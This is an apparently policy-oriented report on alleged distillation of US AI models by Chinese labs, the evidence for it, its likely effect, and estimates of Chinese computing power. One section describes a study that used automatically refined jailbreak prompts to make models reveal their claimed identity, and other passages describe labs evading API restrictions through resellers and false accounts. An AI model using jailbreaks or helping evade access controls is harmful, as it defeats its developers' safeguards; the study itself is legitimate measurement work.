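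The assumed length could easily be too high. When a model works as an agent, each new request usually includes the whole conversation, so adding up the tokens in every exchange can count the same text dozens of times. With only 1,000 new tokens per exchange, the total would be about 16 billion tokens, slightly less than the Olmo 3 data. Labs also discard part of what they collect. But Anthropic could count only the use it detected, and only on its own models. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, and CNAS thinks the true total across US companies is far larger.

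Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from network addresses and account data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. The most telling detail is that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might switch quickly too, but Anthropic also matched the campaign's timing to MiniMax's public product plans.

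OpenAI similarly accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning around the time of R1's release in January 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven labs based in China.

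Not every Chinese company works this way. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) reports that in 2023 ByteDance's founder forbade its researchers from distilling rival models, before US retaliation was much of a commercial worry.

### What Chinese documents show

For its November 2026 investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The developers themselves wrote many of these, which makes them better evidence in one respect than the US companies' accusations. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to a company short of chips because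 a lab pays for an expensive answer once and can use it in training repeatedly.

The Reuters report, as republished by AsiaOne, also describes companies that build software to automate distillation and specialists who prepare the material. The Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though its documents do not tell companies to distil US models. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found military researchers training Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

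In the published examples, the student models are modest and most of the teachers were no longer the best models available. These examples show that distillation is routine in China. They are much weaker evidence about how the strongest models, such as Kimi K3, were trained, because a company has little reason to publish a paper about breaking a supplier's terms.

### The US government's advisory

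Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a much broader accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and the Shanghai start-up StepFun took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as the White House had already alleged in July. Moonshot denied it and credited its own technical advances, according to a Reuters story carried by AskFuzz.

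The advisory contains at least one clear mistake. It lists 12 US models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and late September 2025. At least eight of the 12 came out after R1, though DeepSeek released updated versions of both its models during 2025, which may explain some of these. The list of Moonshot's sources includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model, so Moonshot could have downloaded it. None of this disproves the main accusation, and the agencies may have intelligence they cannot publish, but it suggests nobody checked the details carefully.

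The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement". That inference is weak, because a lab could collect billions of tokens from US models and still owe most of its progress to its own engineering.

### Models that give the wrong name

Chinese models have sometimes told users that they are ChatGPT or Claude, and people often treat this as proof of distillation. A team led from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested this more systematically in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The team asked eight models questions such as "Which team or company developed you?" inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model drop its trained behaviour. Software repeatedly refined the prompts that worked, and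 another model then compared the replies with the facts.

The study's strict measure counts only replies in which a model claims to be another known model. By that measure, DeepSeek V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max each failed about 25 per cent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao almost never did. Doubao's result fits the report that ByteDance banned distillation.

Other results in the study show why a wrong name proves less than it seems to:

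- Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an American model, gave a false identity 29 per cent of the time when it had been through pretraining only. The comparable Qwen model did so 21 per cent of the time. The web is full of text that ChatGPT wrote, and any model that trains on the web absorbs some of it.
- After post-training, the Qwen model's rate fell to zero. A lab can teach a model its own name, so a correct answer does not show that the lab avoided distillation.
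- Microsoft openly trained Phi-4 on GPT outputs, yet it did not have the highest score. It mostly said that Microsoft had made it, sometimes together with OpenAI.
- Some of the jailbreaks invited role-play. When the team excluded prompts that mentioned identity and counted only replies that named another model or company, DeepSeek V3's rate dropped from 25 per cent to 7.

Qwen-Max is the most suspicious case. About a third of its false claims about its identity involved Claude, even though Claude's text was probably much rarer on the web than ChatGPT's. Some of Qwen-Max's replies also closely matched Claude's own replies to the same attack. Claude's outputs were therefore probably in its training data, but the evidence cannot show whether Alibaba collected them from Anthropic or found them in a public dataset.

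The team also had a model score how closely each system's answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek V3 4.10, close to the 4.24 scored by an older version of GPT-4o. Doubao scored 3.72 and Llama 3.63. Again, distillation would produce this pattern, but so would training on a lot of public text from ChatGPT. Models still get confused about their identity. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) found that most of the models they tested were somewhat inconsistent about who they were.

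### Is it theft or standard practice?

At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials told their US counterparts that distillation was a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete, according to a US official whom Reuters interviewed. After the accusations about Kimi K3, China's Commerce Ministry took a harder line in public, saying that the United States had no evidence and no legal basis, and that US companies distil Chinese models too. CSET's translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models while arguing that everybody does it.

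The ministry also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after US ones to be the result of distillation. This argument is not very convincing if a lab can start collecting a new model's answers within a day of its release, as Anthropic says MiniMax did.

The two governments agree that distillation itself is legitimate. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, wrote in July that "legitimate AI distillation" plays a vital role in open innovation, and that he objected only to large-scale, covert copying of proprietary technology. US labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about whether a company may distil a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

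The law gives US companies limited help against distillation, which is not itself illegal. Using OpenAI's or Anthropic's outputs to build a competing model generally breaches the company's terms, but that contract is hard to enforce against a lab in China. Copyright is unlikely to help much either, because US law protects only works with a human author. Using false identities or stealing trade secrets could be a separate offence, depending on the facts. In 2022 and 2023, American academics and small developers worried that they were breaking the same terms, but Lambert knows of no action against any of them.

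As of October, the government had not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Congress may change this with a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible for distillation campaigns. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026.

The accusers have a commercial interest in being believed. Chinese open-weight models have undercut US ones on price for two years, and The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* argues that the advisory presents that advantage as the result of theft. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls and argued for them in its February announcement. It wrote that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as a sign that the controls have failed, when this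 progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from US models. Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own systems, but it cannot see how much they improved a Chinese model, so its interest gives readers the most reason for caution about its claims of improvement.

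## How much would losing those outputs slow Chinese labs?

Nobody has measured how much training on US models' answers improves a Chinese model. According to CNAS, an analyst would have to train the same model twice, with and without those answers, but outsiders don't have the Chinese lab's starting model or data, and training at today's scale costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Both sides therefore argue from how training works and from a few smaller experiments, the most informative of which was run by DeepSeek.

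### The case for a large effect

CNAS argues that gains at one stage of training feed the next. A model trained on good worked solutions can solve more problems during reinforcement learning, so it earns rewards on harder problems and learns better strategies from them. The lab can then use the improved model to write pretraining data for its successor. Outputs from US models can help at each stage. When a Chinese lab trains an open-weight model on Claude's outputs, every other Chinese lab can also benefit by distilling that model, without needing a US account.

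Buying answers also saves chips, because the US company's chips generate the answers. Lambert, who doubts that distillation is crucial, agrees on this point in Interconnects. A lab with more money than chips can in effect buy computing power through an API, and getting around an API ban is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

The saving is largest on hard problems. Suppose DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a certain kind of problem 5 per cent of the time, so that it needs 20 attempts on average to produce one correct solution. CAISI estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 12 times the odds of success, which would mean a success rate of 39 per cent and fewer than three attempts on average. If the Chinese model never solves the problem, more attempts won't produce a solution for it to learn from.

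A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reported no figures to support either view.

In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, the America First Policy Institute argues that a cycle of distillation best explains why the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best US ones since early 2025. But a lab that learned from published papers would also lag behind, and the lag has not been very steady. Epoch AI's estimates ranged from four to 14 months.

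CNAS also points out that these companies compete fiercely and would be unlikely to go to such trouble without some benefit. That is a good reason to think distillation helps them, but weak evidence of how much, because an answer that costs a few cents is worth buying even if it helps only slightly.

### The case for a small effect

Sceptics think distillation is useful mostly for giving a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

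DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a good example of why another model's answers serve badly there. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward r, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets a score, called its advantage:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

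If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. Example solutions help by getting a model to the point where it sometimes succeeds. A lab without them can have the model try many more times, keep the rare successes and train on those, which works but uses more computation.

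Now suppose the lab puts Claude's answers into the group instead. The wrong ones contain Claude's mistakes, and a student that makes different mistakes gains little from learning to avoid them. There is also a mathematical problem. The method weights each advantage by the ratio

(probability of the answer under the model in training) / (probability of the answer under the model that wrote it)

Normally a slightly older copy of the same model wrote the answer, so the ratio stays close to 1. Anthropic does not reveal Claude's probabilities, so a lab cannot calculate the ratio for Claude's answers. Even if it could, small differences would multiply over a long text. If the student gives every token 90 per cent of the probability that Claude gave it, the ratio for a 1,000-token answer is 0.9^1000, or about 10^−46, and the answer has almost no effect on training. Labs can correct each token separately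 instead, but this correction is only approximate.

A cutoff would affect reinforcement learning too, because labs can use a US model to supply problems and grade attempts. But the hard parts are mostly a lab's own engineering, such as building varied tasks and graders that the model being trained cannot exploit.

Lambert adds that using a teacher's answers well is a research problem, and that a strong teacher sometimes makes the student worse for reasons nobody predicted. A quick round of distillation can help a lab a lot with a skill for which it has no training set, but helps much less if it already has one. Lambert concludes that distillation is not a crucial factor in Chinese labs' post-training, and doubts that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months.

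Even Fedasiuk (2026), a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute who wants to punish the Chinese labs, thinks that stopping the campaigns against US labs would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and regards Moonshot's work on "swarms" of cooperating agents as homegrown.

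### R1-Zero: reasoning without example solutions

DeepSeek tested whether a model could learn to reason without any worked solutions in post-training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports the experiment, and a longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), contains most of the detail.

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. It skipped the example solutions most labs would have used next and went straight to reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. In a short instruction, DeepSeek asked the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, with markers around each. A program rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the markers, and nothing graded the reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions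 at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The run took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, which would cost roughly $202,000 at rental prices.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American school pupils, the model's success rate rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent. These are the scores of the resulting model, R1-Zero, and three others, in per cent:

| Test | DeepSeek V3 (conventional post-training) | R1-Zero (no example solutions) | R1 (examples and more reinforcement learning) | OpenAI o1 |
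|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 | – |

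R1-Zero came very close to o1 in mathematics and science without a teacher model, but not in software work. It was barely better than V3 at fixing bugs and much worse at editing code, perhaps partly because it followed format instructions so badly. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks, since checking each attempt takes a long time, so the experiment does not show that the method fails there. But Moonshot and MiniMax mainly wanted coding and tool use from Claude, and R1-Zero is weak evidence that they could easily have done without Claude.

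DeepSeek then turned some of R1-Zero's solutions into a few thousand examples that were easier to read and used them to start R1's training. The AIME score at that stage was 59.0, well below R1-Zero's, and further training raised it to 79.8. The examples made the model more pleasant to use, but most of its mathematical ability came from reinforcement learning.

But the same paper also contains good evidence that a small model gains a great deal from a strong teacher. When DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on two much smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, it got no meaningful improvement on the AIME math benchmark. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning produced a score of 47.0. Training the same model on R1's answers produced 72.6 without any reinforcement learning, although the teacher in this case was Chinese.

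### Had R1-Zero already learned from US models?

R1-Zero was given no example solutions in post-training, but its base model, V3-Base, had been trained on a large part of the web. *DeepSeek-R1* says that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose and that the data ended in July 2024. That cutoff would rule out answers from o1, which came out two months later, but the data may well have included many worked solutions from GPT-4.

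DeepSeek ran a control experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 came out. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3 per cent of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own post-trained version and 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o. On the 2025 contest, which was written after the model's release, it scored 18.1 per cent, against 4.6 per cent for Alibaba's version. So reinforcement learning can improve reasoning in a model that was never trained on a reasoning model's output. The experiment does not rule out that training on ordinary GPT-4 text helped.

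Nobody has shown that the method works on a model trained on no text from US models, and this would be hard to test now that such text is all over the web. But the existing text will stay online, so a Chinese lab could still repeat R1-Zero after losing all access to US models.

### What could replace US outputs?

A lab's own models are the cheapest substitute. To train R1, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of the model write solutions to a large set of problems, and kept only the correct ones. V3 graded some of the answers, and the older V2.5 wrote programs to generate test cases for coding problems. This produced about 800,000 examples, or 4.3 billion tokens. Making them took 5,000 chip-hours, which accounted for about $10,000 of the $294,000 total cost of R1's post-training.

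This weakens the argument that answers from US models save a lot of chips. At the same rate, the 150 to 400 billion tokens in Lambert's estimate would take 174,000 to 464,000 chip-hours, or less than ten days on the 2,048 chips that trained V3. Today's models are larger and agent tasks are longer, so the total could be several times higher, but a big lab could still manage it. The more serious limit is that a lab cannot get solutions from its own model for problems the model never solves.

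Other Chinese models are free to download, so a lab pays only for the chips to run them. Their outputs are good training data for mid-ranked labs, as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model shows. The leading Chinese lab can copy other Chinese models only in skills where a rival is ahead.

US open-weight models, such as OpenAI's GPT-oss, cost equally little, and no later restriction can take back copies already downloaded. But the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the strongest Chinese labs have little to learn from the American ones. That could change if Washington follows Fedasiuk's advice to support American open-weight models with money and computing power. Fedasiuk would treat distilling from them as fair competition, but as they improved, losing access to closed US models would hurt Chinese labs less.

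Paid experts can supply knowledge that no available model has. US labs buy worked solutions and training tasks from specialised companies such as Scale AI. CNAS describes the equivalent Chinese industry as relatively underdeveloped and takes this as a sign that Chinese labs rely on distillation instead. That may be true, but the industry may also be small because answers from US models have been so cheap. China has plenty of people who could do the work.

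To illustrate with invented numbers, if a Chinese mathematics graduate earns $15 an hour and needs an hour for each solution, 600,000 solutions would cost $9 million and take 300 people about a year. $9 million is 900 times what DeepSeek paid for its whole set of examples, but Alibaba spends far more than that on equipment every day. The time would be a bigger problem than the money, especially for long software tasks, which can each take an expert days to demonstrate.

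*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the blog Interconnected (not Lambert's blog), predicts that a Chinese data industry will grow once there is demand. It says a complete cutoff would be a "temporary setback" for labs that rely on distillation, and would hurt independent labs most because larger companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's videos. ByteDance should lose nothing directly if its researchers have followed the founder's ban.

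### Do Claude's safety filters explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking?

If Chinese labs depended heavily on US outputs, their models should be weak wherever US companies refuse to answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than on general tests. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would include few examples of the skill. The US models earned their high scores without those filters, so ordinary customers can hardly access the same abilities.

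The idea is plausible, but other results fit it badly. If filters were the main cause, Chinese models should lag further behind at hacking than at other tasks. CAISI found the opposite for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier at hacking than overall. Chinese models are also far behind on some tests that filters don't affect, such as rewriting a program in another language.

Moonshot may have put its limited chips into skills that customers pay for. CNAS raises the same possibility about Chinese models' relative strength in science and programming and weakness in abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would working on economically useful skills first, and outsiders cannot tell which caused it. The lack of a teacher model may also not fully explain the weakness in hacking. A program can check whether a break-in worked, so Moonshot could have trained the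 skill with reinforcement learning, but it may have lacked the chips or not wanted to.

### Can anyone cut off access?

Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation itself would be unenforceable, because any customer who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. Fedasiuk therefore wants the government to punish the fraud that labs use to get access, and makes four proposals:

- CAISI or another independent body should learn to verify distillation campaigns, so that the government does not have to rely on the accusers' own analysis.
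- The government should sanction labs that run such campaigns, and the middlemen who help them.
- AI services in the United States should have to disclose which models they build on.
- The government and US labs should support American open-weight models.

Only the first two would do much to restrict access. Sanctions could cut a lab off from American cloud services, investors and business customers, and would give it a strong reason to stop. Fedasiuk concedes that a determined lab could still get access through resellers or data-labelling companies in third countries, but hopes to force it into slower, smaller and more expensive channels.

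There is already a large market for getting around the restrictions. CNAS describes "transfer stations", Chinese businesses that resell access to US models and mix many customers' requests together. The biggest reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites has made more than 50,000 sales. One company, CloseAI, lists banned accounts as an ordinary operating expense. Amazon's cloud service also offers Claude and promises customers not to share their prompts with the models' developers, so Anthropic may not see a campaign to collect Claude's outputs there.

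The law also has a gap. BIS does not treat a model's answers as goods covered by export rules, so putting a Chinese lab on the Entity List might not stop a US company from serving it. CNAS wants the president to use emergency economic powers to forbid such services. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April would also require a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them.

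Lambert thinks that fully restricting distillation "seems almost impossible" and that limiting chip sales would achieve far more. US labs could keep their best models out of their APIs and offer them only inside their own products, but Lambert expects no leading lab to give up that business. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert also says that stopping Chinese labs from jailbreaking APIs is important for keeping the US lead. These views are consistent because making distillation harder has some value even if nobody can stop it completely.

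How much enforcement would slow a lab depends on how many examples the lab needs. DeepSeek used 800,000 to turn the Qwen model into a good reasoner, which is 5 per cent of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted. Even if enforcement stopped 95 per cent of that traffic, 800,000 exchanges would still get through. Raw exchanges are less useful than carefully selected examples, and agent work probably needs more of them, but enforcement would still have to be extremely thorough before the labs ran out of material. Keeping a new model from the public for a few months might work better, because labs could collect much less from it during that time. Some people could still get access, though. Fedasiuk mentions that hobbyists on the chat service Discord got into Anthropic's most restricted model before its public release.

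### What a full cutoff would probably do

Even if enforcement worked perfectly and Chinese labs never received another answer from a closed US model, their models would almost certainly keep improving. The labs already have strong models that can write and check training data, a method that raises scores without a teacher model, and all the US text on the web.

Chinese labs would probably find it harder to keep pace. AISI estimates that their lag at hacking fell by two or three months between 2025 and June 2026, and other measures show a similar fall. If distillation caused all of that, which is the most the US official's remark would suggest, losing it might add two or three months to the lag. This estimate is rough. Chinese labs used US outputs before 2025 too, so the effect could be larger, but it would be smaller if engineering caused most of the narrowing. The loss would probably slow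 Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu more than Alibaba or ByteDance, and progress on coding agents more than progress in mathematics.

The lag would not necessarily keep growing after that. If Chinese labs took three months longer to reproduce each new US skill without examples, they would stay three months further behind. The lag would keep growing only if each generation's losses slowed the next, as CNAS's account of compounding gains implies, and if the substitutes did not improve.

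Losing those outputs would make Chinese labs less likely to catch up in the short run, though distillation alone was never likely to get them there. A distilled model can surpass the model it learned from. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, in large part because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. But a Chinese lab that wanted to pass the US frontier and stay ahead would have to find solutions it could not learn from any US model, mostly through large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires chips.

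## How much computing power can Chinese labs use?

Chinese labs do not publish how many chips they use, and cloud companies do not reveal how much computing time they sell to Chinese customers. Analysts therefore either add up the chips Chinese companies could have obtained or estimate how much computing power those companies need to train and serve their models. Two writers for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, tried one method each in early 2026. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips and estimates a total of about 2.8 million "H100-equivalents". The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a chip that calculates a quarter as fast counts as a quarter of an H100.

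| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Sold by Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented in overseas data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

The other writer estimated the total from demand and got nearly the same result. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because ChinaTalk is confident in the number only to within a factor of ten.

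ChinaTalk gives a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents for the total, which matches the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. The four estimates are unlikely to all be far too high or all be far too low. If their errors are independent, the 90 per cent range is about 2.2 to 4 million, or 11 to 20 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

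An official Chinese figure offers a rough check on ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million H100s inside China. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop (a million billion calculations per second) with 16-bit numbers, so this would be about 1.6 million H100s. But an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so if the speech used those, the official figure would be only about 800,000 H100s.

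### Training and inference give different totals

An H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip calculates. This is a reasonable measure for training, because the chip processes thousands of tokens at once and uses each parameter many times after reading it from memory. But a model writes an answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each token. If a model uses 33 billion parameters per token, at one byte each, an H100 that can read 3,300 gigabytes a second can write at most 100 tokens a second for a single user, however fast it calculates.

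Nvidia's H20 calculates at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed but reads memory faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so its limit for the same model is about 120 tokens a second. The table below takes the quantities of four types of chip from ChinaTalk and converts them by calculating speed and by memory speed. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the memory speeds of Huawei's Ascend chips, and those of the two Nvidia chips come from their specifications.

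| Chip | Number in China | H100-equivalents by calculating speed | H100-equivalents by memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 1,810,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 630,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 291,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Total | 2,861,000 | 1,041,000 | 2,847,000 |

Measured by memory speed instead of calculating speed, the same chips count for nearly three times as much. The real figure for inference is somewhere between the two columns, because a chip usually serves many users together and reads the parameters once for all of them, so calculating speed also matters.

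Some analysts measure computing power in units of a newer Nvidia chip, the B300, which counts as about 2.5 H100s. One 2026 estimate puts Chinese compute at about 320,000 B300-equivalents for training and 670,000 for inference. The training figure equals about 800,000 H100s, far below ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. ChinaTalk includes chips rented abroad and counts Chinese chips at their stated speed, so an estimate that does neither will be much lower. Two totals are comparable only if they include the same kinds of chips and measure the same job, such as training or inference.

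### Bought, Chinese-made and smuggled chips

Legal purchases are the easiest to count because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. Nearly half of the legally purchased compute comes from H20s. ChinaTalk left H200s out of its count, as they had not yet arrived. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. The roughly 600,000 H200s that AsiaOne reported in Hong Kong in November would therefore more than double the legal total if the Chinese government let them in.

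Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute. Alibaba's chip business is a distant second, with about 70,000 H100-equivalents. Company reports make the number of chips fairly clear, so most of the uncertainty is about how much computing power each chip provides.

Smuggling is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be comparable to all the computing power Elon Musk's company xAI had at the time.

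Epoch AI combined two estimates of smuggled computing power. For one, it added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public, which total 282,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about 25 per cent of smuggled chips are detected, partly because investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud at similar rates, but it allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If every allegation were true, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply about 350,000 H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10 per cent about 2.8 million. After discounting doubtful allegations, Epoch AI got a median of 530,000.

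The other estimate starts from the Chinese grey market, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in 2024 (between 38 and 150) by the number of chips each sold in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), and got 700,000 chips. The two methods agree reasonably well, but both have such wide ranges that some agreement was almost certain.

Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of Epoch AI's list. In the larger one, the US Justice Department accuses several employees of Supermicro, a US server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment explicitly says that servers worth $510 million reached China, and other passages suggest that most of the rest did too. When the case became public, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for smuggling in 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimate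 could easily change again.

Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones, since Nvidia will not service large clusters of them. It is unclear how well other engineers can keep them running.

### Rented chips and the Megaspeed case

The other large case on Epoch AI's list is Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese firms and is under investigation for allegedly diverting other chips to China.

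Epoch AI relies on a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, leaving a difference of about 50,000, most of them apparently from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Megaspeed's chief executive came under scrutiny for close ties to China.

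Those facts do not establish that the 50,000 chips went to China. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia had not catalogued. Epoch AI puts them at about 111,000 H100-equivalents in its list of allegations, but its model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

An analyst could easily count the same chip twice, as Megaspeed's imports show. A chip that Megaspeed imported counts as rented if a Chinese customer is using it in Malaysia, and as smuggled if someone has moved it to China. If the 86,000 catalogued chips are a similar mix to the missing ones, they are equivalent to about 190,000 H100s. If Chinese companies rented all of them, they would make up nearly a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate for all rented compute.

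ChinaTalk estimated the rest of the rented total by adding up known projects, including Tencent's and Alibaba's in South-East Asia, plus an allowance for undiscovered deals. The biggest uncertainty is a data centre cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the US company Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four major US cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

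*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents for the computing power Chinese companies rent from cloud providers. The upper end is the most they could be renting, not an estimate of what they do rent. US cloud companies hold about 16 million H100-equivalents, and US labs use a large part of that.

Chinese labs can probably use rented chips overseas for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts this because signals take too long to travel between China and the data centres. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, while the engineers in China only need to send instructions and training data. Distance becomes a serious problem when a lab splits a single run between far-apart sites. Tencent's president expects the November 2026 rule on overseas chips to delay the training of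 the company's next models, which suggests that Tencent can train on them. A reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle than distance.

Chinese labs can lose rented chips faster than any other part of their supply, because an overseas data centre can end a contract, while Washington cannot take back a chip that is already in China, whether it was bought legally or smuggled. By ChinaTalk's count, ending all rentals would remove more than a third of the compute available to Chinese companies, while ending legal sales and smuggling would remove none at first. Ending sales and smuggling would hurt Chinese labs later, as US labs bought newer chips and Chinese labs could add only domestic ones.

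### How much more do US companies have?

Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. Rhodium estimates that US data centre investment will be about $800 billion, as reported in Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The Chinese figure is about 17 per cent of the American one.

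The gap in new chips is even wider if China has to rely on its own. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States will produce about 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. The American figure equals about 17 million H100-equivalents, six times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power Chinese companies could use in early 2026. Some of the American chips will go to other countries, including to data centres that rent to Chinese labs.

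Companies are harder to compare because the owner of a chip is often not its user. For example, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute each leading US developer uses, including what it rents or gets from a parent company. The distinction matters just as much for ByteDance and Alibaba, whose chips also run video recommendations, online shops and other firms' cloud services.

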